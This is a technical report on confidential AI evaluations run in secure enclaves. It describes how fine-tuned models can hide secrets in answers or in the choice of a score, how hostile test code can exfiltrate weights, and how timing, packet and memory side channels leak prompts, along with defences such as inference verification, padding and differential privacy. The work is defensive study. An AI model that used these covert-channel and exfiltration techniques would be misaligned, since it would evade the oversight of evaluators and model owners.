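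Hiding the secrets also made the models worse. The better model's scores fell by 11.3% on two general benchmarks and by 19.4% on a test of following precise instructions. An owner that wants a high score would hesitate to accept these losses, but a state that wants its model to look weak might not mind. Human readers who knew what to look for correctly classified about 80% of single answers as compromised or clean, often because of odd spelling or capital letters. When they saw a compromised answer next to a clean one, they correctly told them apart in 86% to 91% of cases.

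Brief retraining removes the hidden behaviour. After about 1,500 ordinary examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and after 7,000 it was no better than chance. This is of little use to evaluators, because the retrained model would no longer be the one they are supposed to test.

Paraphrasing is more practical, since Meier and colleagues could read the secret only from the exact tokens. The enclave can grade the original answer and release a paraphrase. Duddu and He (2026) describe a similar step in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. A monitor inside the enclave checks each output and paraphrases any that seem to contain sensitive information. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it would not remove a signal carried by the choice between two correct methods.

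### A hidden fact in a score

A model has much less room to hide secrets in a score than in free text. The experiment closest to a confidential evaluation is in *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026). In its system, a language model in an enclave reads someone's private records and issues a signed statement about that person, such as a rating of how well they know a type of product. The recipient sees the rating but not the records. The recipient may also supply a fine-tuned version of the model, and could train it to reveal more than the rating.

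The researchers had an open model with 7 billion parameters rate customers' knowledge of electronics from 0 to 100, based on their real Amazon purchase histories. They fine-tuned the model to hint at a yes-or-no fact through its choice of score. A score counted as valid only if it was within 5 points of the original model's score, so that it would still look reasonable to the customer.

The researchers tried this with two facts. One was whether the customer was male or female, which always appeared at the start of the records. The other was whether the customer had bought a Labubu doll, a collectible toy, which they added as an artificial purchase at a random point. Each fact split the customers evenly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they also trained versions that could ignore the 5-point limit and output the fact directly.

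| Hidden fact | Recovered without the limit | Recovered within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 97–100% | 55–65% |
| Bought the doll | 85–95% | 45–55% |

The limit made the signal for the customer's sex very weak and reduced the signal for the doll to about chance. In Smith's measure of leakage, raising the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 65% counts as about 0.4 bits. A score with eleven permitted values could carry up to 3.5 bits, so the attack used only a small part of that capacity.

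Breckenridge and colleagues warn that their figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, not strong evidence of privacy. They note that the result for the doll may partly reflect the model's difficulty in noticing a single purchase. But the versions without the limit usually did notice it, so the limit probably accounts for most of the drop. The researchers also expect the stronger attacks on free text to become feasible again if the model adds a written justification to its score. An evaluation that releases a short explanation with each grade would have the same problem.

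Weak signals add up over repeated use of the same data. If each score revealed the same fact with 60% accuracy and the errors were independent, a majority vote over about 65 scores would be right 95% of the time. Repeated scores from one model would probably share many errors, so the vote would work better with scores from differently trained models.

A confidential evaluation gives the attacker two advantages that the experiment did not. First, the model owner keeps the weights and training data secret. In the experiment, the fine-tuned weights and training data were public, and every training example had to look legitimate. Second, the researchers could compare each score with the original model's score, but an evaluator has no unmodified version of the owner's model and so cannot tell whether a score is 5 points too high or too low.

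### Test code that hides weights

The evaluator's code can smuggle secrets in the other direction by packing the model's weights into the decimal places of a score, as described earlier. If the code controls how the model picks its words, it could also hide the weights in normal-looking answers.

Where possible, the owner's code should generate the answers and pass them directly to the release stage, so that the evaluator's code can read but not change them. This does not work for some tests, such as those in which the evaluator alters the model's activations while the model is writing, or runs a long task in which the evaluator's software handles every message. When the evaluator's code calculates statistics from the weights, the owner usually cannot check the result independently. The main protection is then a cap on the number of possible results.

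The owner can check whether the model would have produced a given written answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* develops this method, called inference verification, for cases where an attacker has taken over a company's servers. Hostile test code in an enclave poses much the same problem.

### Replaying answers with the same seed

The random numbers used to choose a model's tokens come from a generator, and the generator's starting value, the seed, determines all of them. With the same weights, prompt and seed, the model should write the same text every time. In one common method, a random number is added to each token's score, and the token with the highest sum is chosen.

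A trusted copy of the model verifies an answer by using the recorded prompt, seed and answer to calculate which token should have been selected at each position. It can check the whole answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it.

Even honest copies sometimes disagree, because rounding errors depend on the order in which processors add numbers. Suppose that at one position the word "so" has a total of 5.31, "then" has 5.30 and "hence" has 2.10. Rounding could easily swap "so" and "then", but it could not give "hence" the highest total. The verifier therefore scores each token by how plausibly rounding could explain it, and flags tokens whose scores fall below a threshold.

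The verifier limits how much hostile code can hide without being flagged. If it would accept either of two tokens at a position, the choice between them can carry one bit, while a position where it would accept only one token can carry nothing. The sum over all positions limits how much the whole answer can hide, whatever method the code uses.

The researchers tested this on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using four open models. The prompt and seed fully determined about 98% of tokens. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the accepted tokens could carry less than 0.5% of the information that freely chosen tokens could, at a false alarm rate below 1%. An attacker would therefore need more than 200 times as long to steal the weights, so a terabyte that could be stolen in about a day without verification would take over 200 days.

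In the earlier example of an evaluation with 10,000 answers, the same percentage would reduce the space for stolen weights from 42 megabytes to about 0.2 megabytes. The answers would remain just as useful for distillation, since text with no hidden data passes the check.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied how to turn these scores into an alarm. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed in honest replays, but 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one such token. The original method did not specify how to combine evidence from many tokens. When the researchers made it raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised false alarms on nearly every series of honest answers and missed one kind of attack completely.

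The researchers' own detector keeps a running measure of suspicion that starts at 1. After each answer, the measure rises if the answer contains disagreements that rounding is unlikely to explain, and otherwise stays the same or falls. The researchers set the step sizes so that honest answers do not raise the measure on average. If all the answers are honest, the measure has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in estimating how often honest answers contain such disagreements brings the total chance of a false alarm to 1%.

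An attacker who did not know the seed had to choose words without knowing which disagreements would look like rounding. The detector caught this attacker in all 1,000 simulated series for each of four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only where two words, such as "so" and "then", were nearly tied. On one model, this attacker hid 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off an alarm.

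At that rate, a 2,000-token answer carries about 60 bits, so stealing a terabyte of weights would be impractical. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still get out. The 208-bit change to a public model described earlier would fit into four answers. The enclave should therefore generate the seed itself and hide it from the evaluator's code. This is possible only if that code doesn't have to pick the tokens.

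Kezins (2026) found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that the original bound is weaker when an adversary chooses the prompts, as an evaluator does.

The owner can run the verification inside the enclave and, as with a detector for distillation, receive only a one-bit alarm.

### Why replay does not protect the test

Replay detects differences between what the model should have written and what left the enclave. If the owner has trained the model to leak its inputs through its outputs, replay can't detect the leak, because a trusted copy run with the same weights, questions and seed produces the same outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* acknowledges a similar gap, since its method offers no defence against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights.

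Replay with the owner's weights protects the owner against hostile test code. It does not protect the evaluator against a hostile model, because the evaluator would need an honest model to compare with, and only the owner could provide one.

Examining the model's internal activity might work better. Breckenridge and colleagues cite research that used internal activity alone to detect that a model was hiding information. An evaluator could run a similar tool in the enclave, but it would have to work on an unfamiliar model whose owner may have trained it to avoid detection. Restricting what any model can send is a more dependable defence.

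### Confinement and fixed output sizes

Computer security has long dealt with programs that must read a secret without passing it on. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built Ryoan, a system that confines untrusted programs inside enclaves. In their main example, a customer sends health data to the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which passes part of the work to Amazon, and the customer trusts neither company.

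Ryoan applies these rules to each program:

- The program receives its complete input before it starts, and processes it only once.
- After reading the input, it cannot use the network or permanent storage.
- A formula fixed in advance sets the size of the output from the size of the input. Ryoan pads shorter outputs and cuts longer ones.
- Ryoan clears the program's memory before the next request.

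The fixed output size prevents a program from signalling through length, but a padded one-kilobyte message can still contain almost a kilobyte of secrets. This is safe in Ryoan because the final output goes only to the customer, who already knows the data. In a confidential evaluation, the result goes to the other party, so the parties also have to restrict its contents.

Ryoan's labels suggest a way to organise checks on what each party receives. Each piece of data carries a label for every party whose secrets it may contain, and a company's program can remove only that company's label. An evaluation's result would carry both the owner's label and the evaluator's. A program approved by the owner would have to remove the owner's label before the evaluator received the result, and this program could first check that the result had the agreed format. A program approved by the evaluator would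 do the same for anything sent to the owner.

Confinement gives little protection if the permitted output is a model. Some evaluators fine-tune a model to see what it could do with further training, and the resulting weights may contain the training data. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) that malicious training code could hide 70% of a 10,000-document training set in a text classifier without making it less accurate. According to *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), audits of secure data facilities typically look for copied files, not for data encoded in a model's weights.

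In *DLBOX*, Hur, Kim and colleagues respond with an enclave that accepts only training code that treats every example the same way. This blocks several known attacks and adds about 4% to training time. But they consider preventing all leakage infeasible, because a useful model has to retain some information about its training data. An evaluator that fine-tunes the owner's model should therefore have the enclave destroy the new weights after the test.

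### Grading inside the enclave, one item at a time

If the enclave grades the answers and releases only a score, a hostile model cannot send a message to the owner through its wording. It can affect the score only by getting items right or wrong, so it can send at most 5.7 bits on a 50-item test.

How the model can use those bits depends on whether it receives the items together. If it could read all 50 questions before answering, it could produce almost any total within its ability, and so send the owner about five bits on any subject. If it receives each item separately, with no memory of the others, each answer can depend only on that item, so the total can reveal little more than how many items have some feature the owner chose in advance.

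Suppose the owner has trained its model to fail every question about a particular type of industrial controller. The model would normally score about 40 out of 50, but six questions mention the controller, so it scores about 35. Scores ordinarily vary at random by up to 2.8 questions, so the owner cannot be sure that the controller questions caused the drop. Subscores or results for each question would make the signal much clearer.

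Weights do not change during a test, so only the surrounding code can carry information from one item to the next. The enclave can prevent this by restarting the owner's code for each item and clearing the files and stored calculations from the previous one. This takes longer, especially if a large model must be reloaded each time.

Breckenridge and colleagues think the most reliable defence is to remove unnecessary information from the model's input, because a model cannot reveal what it has never seen. For a test, the evaluator would leave out topic headings, item numbers and grading notes. They also suggest coarser scores. A score from 0 to 10 can carry at most 3.5 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a score from 0 to 100.

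### Committing to the weights before the test exists

An owner that knows something about a test can train its model to react to particular questions. To prevent this, the evaluator can ask for a hash of the weights before writing the test. When the owner later uploads the weights, the enclave hashes them and runs the test only if the two hashes match.

This stops the owner from tailoring the weights to the finished questions, but the model can still react to subjects that the owner guessed in advance. It can also send secrets that nobody knew when the owner trained it. In Meier and colleagues' experiments, the better model transmitted new secrets just as accurately as those used in training.

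Committing early can also be impractical if the evaluator needs six months to write a test, because the owner may have replaced the model by then. A quicker method is to write a large pool of questions in advance and have the enclave draw 50 at random after the owner has committed to the weights. The owner might still learn about the pool before committing, but it could not know which questions would be drawn.

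The commitment protects only the first model tested. If the evaluator reuses the questions for the next version, the owner will have trained that version after seeing the first score. A similar commitment by the evaluator would do little to protect the owner, because the evaluator can write code that copies the weights without knowing them in advance.

### Running the same test again

Clearing the memory between runs stops a model from continuing a message where it left off, but a model with access to fresh random numbers can still reveal more each time. Hunt and colleagues point out that a hostile program can use those numbers to pick a different part of its input to reveal in each run, and so eventually reveal all of it if the user keeps submitting the same data.

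A fixed seed prevents this. If the weights, questions and seed are all the same, and the enclave also avoids differences in rounding, a second run gives the same score and the owner learns nothing new. But the evaluator then can't repeat the test to see how much the score varies by chance. If the evaluator needs to know, the enclave can run the test ten times with different seeds and release only the average, rounded to a whole number of items.

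## What timing, length and memory use reveal

Even if the model and the test code are honest, the time and memory they use depend on the questions and answers. A language model writes one token at a time and spends about equally long on each, so a 400-token answer takes roughly twenty times as long as a 20-token one. Encryption hides the words of a message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule for encrypted web traffic:

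size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Parties other than the enclave's host may also be able to observe these signals. A network provider sees the traffic, and another customer may be using the same machine. Whoever pays for the enclave may be billed by the second, which reveals the running time.

### What the total running time reveals

Suppose the enclave works through 50 items in sequence, and the model takes 1 second to refuse and 20 seconds to write a full answer. The host sees only that the run took 620 seconds. It can solve for the number of refusals, r:

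1 × r + 20 × (50 − r) = 620

Solving for the number of refusals gives r = 20. Each of the 51 possible values of r produces a different running time, so the time reveals up to 5.7 bits, as many as a total score, and should count against the output budget. If the model owner is the host, it learns roughly how much of the test covers subjects that its model refuses to discuss. An evaluator who pays the bill learns the refusal rate, even if the parties agreed to release only a pass or fail.

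Real answers vary in length. If the time for a full answer has a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the total for 30 answers has a standard deviation of 33 seconds, and the host's estimate of the number of refusals would usually still be within three or four of the true count. An owner can find the average time by running its own model on similar questions. A host that can also see when each item ends learns the position of each refusal in the test.

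Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, measured how well total response time reveals a model's answer. They asked models to sort short texts into two classes and explain each choice, and the explanations tended to be longer for one class than for the other. Using only response times measured over the internet, they correctly identified GPT-4o's chosen class 74.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their prompts contained worked examples that exaggerated the difference in length, which raised the success rate by about 15% on average.

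On a private machine, the correlation between the number of tokens and the response time was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o it was 0.37, probably in part because other customers' requests caused delays. An enclave that runs one evaluation is more like the private machine, so the number of tokens would probably be easier to infer from its response times.

Many evaluations use a second language model to grade the answers. If the grader explains its verdicts and writes more about unsafe answers than safe ones, the running time reveals something about the verdicts, even if no explanation leaves the enclave. The running time of a multilingual test can also reveal something about which languages it uses, because some languages need more tokens for the same text. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used response times and the lengths of encrypted texts to identify which of 10 to 13 languages a model was translating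 into, with an average precision of 76% to 83%.

### What streamed answers reveal

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has written it. An observer can subtract the constant part of each encrypted packet's size to get the length of the token inside. "The cat sat", for example, might appear as tokens of 3, 4 and 4 characters, counting the spaces. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to write plausible sentences that fitted such sequences of lengths. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reconstructed about 27% of the responses.

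McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on phrasings not used in training. They scored each classifier by its average precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 models. The paper's detailed results show scores above 98% for only 12 of these, although its text claims this for all 17.

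The paper also estimates how well an observer could find conversations about money laundering if they made up only one in about 10,000. For 17 models, it projects that the observer could find 20% of them without any false alarms, but this is extrapolated from a much smaller test. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions in that test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, more than nine in ten flagged conversations would be false alarms. In an evaluation, the observer already knows that the traffic comes from a test and may only want to know which of a few subjects each question covers, so the results for common topics are more relevant than the 10,000-to-1 projection.

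Packet sizes reveal more when the model uses speculative decoding, which speeds up writing by having a fast program guess several tokens ahead and the main model check them all in one step. Each step produces several tokens when the text is predictable but only one when it is surprising. Wei and colleagues recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions and tried to identify which question had produced a new recording. With little randomness in the model's answers, they succeeded between 77.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the method of guessing ahead. With more randomness, the range was 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for chance. When they reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40%. The attack would therefore work best against an evaluator who copies items from a public benchmark.

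Speculative decoding can also expose the model owner's data. One method, REST, finds its guesses in a stored collection of text, so tokens that arrive together must appear in that collection. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours by asking for text that continued phrases they had already found. An evaluator who received streamed answers could do the same if the owner's collection contained private data.

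Traffic patterns can identify the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), observers identified models from encrypted traffic with 93.2% accuracy, which fell to 69.5% when users reworded their prompts. A network company might discover which company's unreleased model an evaluator was testing if it had recordings of that model's traffic for comparison.

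These attacks don't transfer directly to an enclave that releases all its answers together, because they assume that an observer can see the answers arriving in pieces. They become relevant if the evaluator's software runs on a separate machine and receives each token as the model generates it. A model spread over several machines also exchanges messages between them for every token, so the host could count tokens from that traffic even if the enclave held every answer until the end.

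### Shared caches and neighbouring processors

Other attacks require the observer to share equipment with the model. A server can store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them to respond faster to another prompt that begins the same way. Another user can therefore test a guess about someone's prompt by sending the guess and timing the response, then extend a correct guess piece by piece. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes three such attacks that reconstructed prompts with a reported success rate of 100%.

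An enclave that runs one confidential evaluation and then shuts down gives nobody else a chance to send guesses. If the owner keeps it running for several evaluators, one evaluator could use such guesses to find out what another had asked. *Governing the KV Cache* prevents this by adding a secret value for each user to the labels of stored calculations, so that one user's prompt never matches another's. Within a single test, items with the same opening would still run faster, which could reveal to the host that they share a template. Switching the cache off prevents both leaks, but the model then has to process the shared opening again for every item.

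A model running on its own rented graphics processor can still leak information to other customers on the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied servers in which several processors share the main memory. A customer on one processor repeatedly timed how long it took to read its own data. The reads slowed slightly while a model on another processor was writing to main memory, and the length of each slow period indicated the length of the model's answer.

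When the researchers set the answer lengths, their estimates put the answers in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model decided where to stop. These results leave out runs in which the attack could not separate one answer from the next, which happened in three of nine runs for the three larger models.

The attack could also detect refusals when they were much shorter than answers. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it distinguished the two with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it reached 65% and 82% in two runs and failed in a third. It never worked reliably on Llama 3.1 8B, and it could not work on Mistral 7B because that model mostly answered the forbidden questions at full length.

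These results depend on unusual conditions. The requests had to be about two seconds apart, and the model had to keep moving large amounts of data to main memory, typically because it did not fit on its own processor. A common production system that wrote to main memory in short bursts gave no usable signal. A model that fits on one processor, like the one Google opened to evaluators in 2026, would probably reveal little this way. Hostile test code could still create the traffic on purpose, since two cooperating programs sent 20 bits per second through the same channel.

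*PAGE404* (2026) uses a different signal, delays in moving blocks of memory, to detect when a model reads a prompt and when it finishes writing. An observer can estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer from these times. The test used only 20 prompts, one at a time, on a model with 1 billion parameters. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey published in May, found that nobody had systematically studied leaks from language-model caches or speculative decoding inside enclaves. The accuracy figures from ordinary servers are therefore only a rough guide to what a host could learn.

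### What memory addresses reveal

The most serious result for confidential evaluations comes from an enclave. Enclaves encrypt the contents of memory, but the host can still observe which addresses the processor uses. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a host can reconstruct prompts from those addresses.

Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into tokens. For the word "cat", it might look up "c", "a" and "t" in one table, then check in another whether it can join "c" to "a" or "a" to "t". If it next checks "ca" with "t", it must have joined the first two letters. The tables stay in the same place in memory while the program runs. A host can learn their layout by submitting its own prompts, then record the lookups for a secret prompt and work out the text from them. An attack called TDXRay did this to an enclave based on Intel's TDX.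 Lee and colleagues report that its reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the original prompts.

This attack matters most when the model owner is also the host, as Google was in 2026, because it reveals the questions themselves. The owner would first need to run known prompts through the same tokenizer, which it could present as a routine warm-up. The evaluator can insist on a restart afterwards, which gives the tables a new layout.

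The text of answers can leak when a program converts tokens back into words. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the output of models on laptops and desktops by observing which parts of the processor's cache this conversion uses. The attack requires a hostile program on the same machine and did not target an enclave.

The standard defence is oblivious memory access, which makes the addresses independent of the data. In one version, the enclave secretly shuffles the table and keeps each entry it has used in a small private store. When it needs an entry again, it uses the one in the store and reads an unused dummy slot from the table, so the host never sees a repeated address. The enclave has to reshuffle the table after a fixed number of lookups.

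Conventional oblivious access made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and roughly tripled the wait for the first token. Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, keeps several shuffled copies so that it can reshuffle one while using another. For three of the four models they tested, it was as fast as an unprotected system on very long prompts, but the wait for the first token was about twice as long on prompts of 2,000 words. OTRO's tokenizer needs about 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory. Even the conventional method might be acceptable in an evaluation, because nobody is waiting for the first token.

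Oblivious access still leaves the length of each prompt visible. Lee and colleagues calculated how much this reveals about a prompt chosen at random from 20,000 known ones. Identifying the prompt takes 14.29 bits of information, and its length in bytes provides 8.75 of them, leaving the equivalent of about 47 equally likely candidates. For prompts over 500 bytes, only about two candidates remain. An evaluator should therefore pad the questions to a common length before uploading them.

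An evaluator that knows the model's tokenizer could avoid most of this problem by converting the questions into tokens on its own machine and uploading the tokens. If the answers are released, it could convert them back to text there as well. The owner would have to disclose the tokenizer, and any grading inside the enclave would have to either work on tokens or use oblivious access.

### Defences for streamed answers

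Companies that stream answers have tried to disguise packet sizes and timing. The first three rows of the table give McDonald and Bar Or's results for GPT-4o mini, which still leaked an unusual amount of information under these defences. The last three give Wei and colleagues' results for REST, the most exposed of the methods they tested.

| Defence | What the observer infers | Without defence | With defence | Cost |
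|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Topic | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data, amount not reported |
| Five tokens per packet | Topic | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Injected fake packets | Topic | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Which of 50 questions | 100% | 27–34% | Up to 8.7 times the text data |
| Tokens from 20 steps per packet | Which of 50 questions | 100% | 52% | Longer waits between packets |
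| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Which of 50 questions | 100% | 2% | 230 times the text data |

Putting five tokens in each packet removed most of the risk for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested. After they reported the problem, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences, so the results for the 28 models describe earlier versions of those services.

Disguising one feature of the traffic often leaves others exposed. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined several features and recovered on average about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, despite the padding and batching then in use. They first collected conversations from the same application, then had language models write text that resembled the closest matches and fitted the observed traffic. A reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in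 meaning to the original, so a successful one could still get important details wrong.

### One release at a preset time

An evaluation can avoid these half-measures by not streaming. The enclave collects all the answers, pads them to the same length, and releases them together. The padding adds little data. At about 4.5 characters per token, a 2,000-token answer takes up 9,000 bytes, so 50 answers padded to 10,000 bytes each total only half a megabyte.

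The parties also have to hide the running time. In the example with 50 items, they could agree that the enclave will release the result after exactly 1,000 seconds, which is enough for 50 full answers. A run that needed 620 seconds would then take 61% longer. The enclave has to hold back error messages until then too, since an early failure would also leak information. It should also reserve the maximum memory at the start, so that its memory use does not grow with the length of the answers.

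Waiting until the preset time hides the total running time, but a host that can see when the processor is busy can still tell how long each item takes. To hide this as well, the model can keep writing after each answer until it reaches the maximum length, and the enclave can discard the extra text. Every item then takes 20 seconds, whether the model refuses or not. This also stops a hostile model from signalling through the length of its answers.

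The added time depends on how much the answers vary in length. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated that delaying every translation to match the slowest language would add about 13% to the average time for two models and 93% for a third. The increase could be much larger for reasoning models. If the average answer is 3,000 tokens but the limit is 30,000, filling every answer to the limit takes ten times as long. A lower limit takes less time but cuts off some long answers, which can reduce the score. The parties can run public questions first to see how often the model reaches the limit.

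Asking the model to write answers of equal length does not reliably prevent leakage. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie requested 60-word explanations, an observer's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

The simplest defence against other customers on the same machine is to rent the whole server. If that is too expensive, the host can keep the other customers' data in main memory managed by a separate memory controller. In Song and colleagues' tests, this reduced the slowdown that another customer could measure from 336 billionths of a second to 0.3. The evaluator has to trust the host to set up this separation, which offers no protection if the host is the observer.

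A preset release time is harder to arrange when the evaluator's software has to respond to the model during a task. If the software and the model both run inside the enclave, they can exchange messages without using the network. If the task needs an outside service, the enclave can send one message of fixed size at fixed intervals, sending a dummy message when the model has nothing to send. Suppose a task has 200 steps that take 5 seconds on average but sometimes 30. It would take about 17 minutes without the schedule and 100 minutes with one message every 30 seconds.

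## Adding noise to scores from small test sets

Padding and a preset release time stop a model owner from learning about the test from how long the evaluation takes, but the owner may still receive a score. The enclave can add a random number to the score before releasing it, so that the score reveals little about any one question. Differential privacy is the standard method for deciding how large that number has to be. Statistical agencies and technology companies use it mainly to protect the people in a dataset, but in a confidential evaluation the records to protect are the test items.

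### The guarantee for one item

Take two tests, S and S′, that are identical except for one item. A program A that computes a result from the test is ε-differentially private if this holds for every such pair and every set O of possible results:

P( A(S) is in O ) ≤ e^ε × P( A(S′) is in O )

When ε is small, the probability of any particular result is almost the same whichever of the two items is in the test. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on the test, and at ε = 1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.72.

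Suppose an owner knows 49 of the 50 items and thinks there is an even chance that the last one concerns a particular industrial controller. An exact score could reveal whether it does. After a release with ε = 1, the owner can be at most 73% sure, because the limit is e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Organisations choose very different values of ε. The blogger Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* reports 0.2 for a Microsoft dataset on internet coverage, 2 to 16 for data Apple collects from customers' devices, and 9.98 for an Israeli dataset of births. These figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft's applies to a whole person and Apple's apply to only one day of a person's data.

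### Laplace noise on a total score

Replacing one item changes the number of correct answers by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism uses this fact. It releases the number of correct answers plus a random number z, which it draws with this probability density:

density of z = (ε / 2) × e^(−ε|z|)

Suppose the model scores 40 on S and 39 on S′. For any released value a, the ratio of the two densities is:

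e^(−ε|a − 40|) / e^(−ε|a − 39|) = e^( ε × (|a − 39| − |a − 40|) ) ≤ e^ε

The last step holds because any number's distances from 39 and 40 differ by at most 1. The same argument works for any two scores that differ by at most 1, so the released score satisfies the definition.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is 1.4 items at ε = 1, or 2.8 percentage points on a 50-item test. If the enclave rounds the result, it reports a true score of 40 as 40 in 39% of cases, as 39 or 41 in 38%, and as a score further from 40 in the rest.

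A test this small is inaccurate even without added noise. If a model can answer half of all questions on a subject, luck in the choice of questions gives its score a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise raises the total standard deviation only to 7.6 points. The table shows the same calculation for other values of ε.

| ε | Noise in items | Noise in points | Total error in points | Owner's certainty, starting from 50% |
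|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.1 | at most 95% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 | at most 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 9.1 | at most 62% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 28 | 29 | at most 52% |
| 0.05 | 28 | 57 | 57 | at most 51% |

Noise at ε = 1 therefore makes a single score only slightly less accurate. But the calculation assumes that the model receives one item at a time. If it received all 50 together, a hostile owner could train it to answer everything wrongly whenever a certain question appeared. Replacing that one item could then change the score by 50, so the noise would have to be 50 times larger.

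The enclave should release only a whole number from 0 to 50, as with an exact score, so it has to round the noisy score and change anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 50 to 50. This does not weaken the guarantee, since Dwork and colleagues note that processing a differentially private result keeps it equally private, as long as the processing does not use the test again.

An evaluation that adds noise to its scores still needs an output budget. By Dwork and colleagues' bound, a noisy result with ε = 1 could carry up to 72 bits about a 50-item test as a whole. Rounding the result to one of 51 possible scores limits this to 5.7 bits.

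### Twenty scores from the same test

Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of successive releases add up, even if the owner chooses each submission after seeing the earlier scores. If each of twenty scores has ε = 1, the total ε is 20, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 485 million.

To keep the total ε at 1 across 20 scores, each score can use only ε = 0.05. The noise then has a standard deviation of 28 items, or 57 points, and exceeds 25 items in 29% of releases, which makes the scores useless. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Even if all 20 scores came from the same model, the noise in their average would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 items, compared with 1.4 for a single release with ε = 1.

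Advanced composition is a more careful way of adding up. It uses a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the definition. In return, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, m, when each release has a small ε:

total ε = √(2m × ln(1/δ)) × ε + m × ε × (e^ε − 1)

The table below compares the methods for 20 scores with a total ε of 1. In the last row, the total ε is calculated exactly, and the noise is Gaussian instead of Laplace, meaning it follows a bell curve.

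| Method | δ | Noise in items | Noise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 0 | 28 | 57 |
| Advanced composition | 0.00001 | 32 | 63 |
| Advanced composition | 0.01 | 21 | 42 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00001 | 17 | 33 |

At δ = 0.00001, advanced composition needs more noise than simple addition. With 20 releases, it helps only if δ is above about 0.000125. A δ of 0.01 is too large for a small test, because the definition would allow a program that had a 1% chance of publishing each item in full, and so published half an item on average. Gaussian noise gives the smallest error, but that error is still 33 points, which makes a score worthless.

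These methods suit larger datasets and more releases. For 1,000 scores on a 10,000-item test, advanced composition reduces the noise from 14 points to 2.2. A bigger test also reduces the noise even with basic composition. For 20 scores on a 1,000-item test, basic composition adds only 2.8 points, because the same noise of 28 items is a much smaller share of the total.

### A noisy pass or fail

If the owner needs only a verdict, the enclave can add noise to the score, compare the result with the pass mark and release a pass or fail. The chance that noise reverses the verdict depends on d, the distance in items between the true score and the pass mark:

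chance of reversal = ½ × e^(−εd)

With a pass mark of 30 and ε = 1, a model that scores 33 fails only if the noise is below −3, which happens about 2.5% of the time.

| Distance from the pass mark | Chance of reversal at ε = 1 | Chance of reversal at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 items | 50% | 50% |
| 1 item | 18% | 48% |
| 2 items | 7% | 45% |
| 3 items | 2.5% | 43% |
| 5 items | 0.3% | 39% |

If the enclave returns 20 verdicts and keeps the total ε at 1, the right-hand column applies, and each verdict is little better than a coin toss.

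Adding noise to the score works better than reversing finished verdicts at random. To give the same guarantee at ε = 1, random reversal would have to change 27% of all verdicts, including those for models far from the pass mark.

Luck in the choice of questions is still a larger problem than the added noise. A model that can answer 66% of all such questions averages 33 out of 50, but even without noise it has about a 15% chance of failing by scoring below 30. Noise at ε = 1 raises that chance to about 20%.

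The evaluator already knows the test, so the enclave can send it the exact score and add noise only to the model owner's copy. The noise protects the test until the evaluator publishes the exact score or visibly acts on it.

### Spending the budget only on surprises

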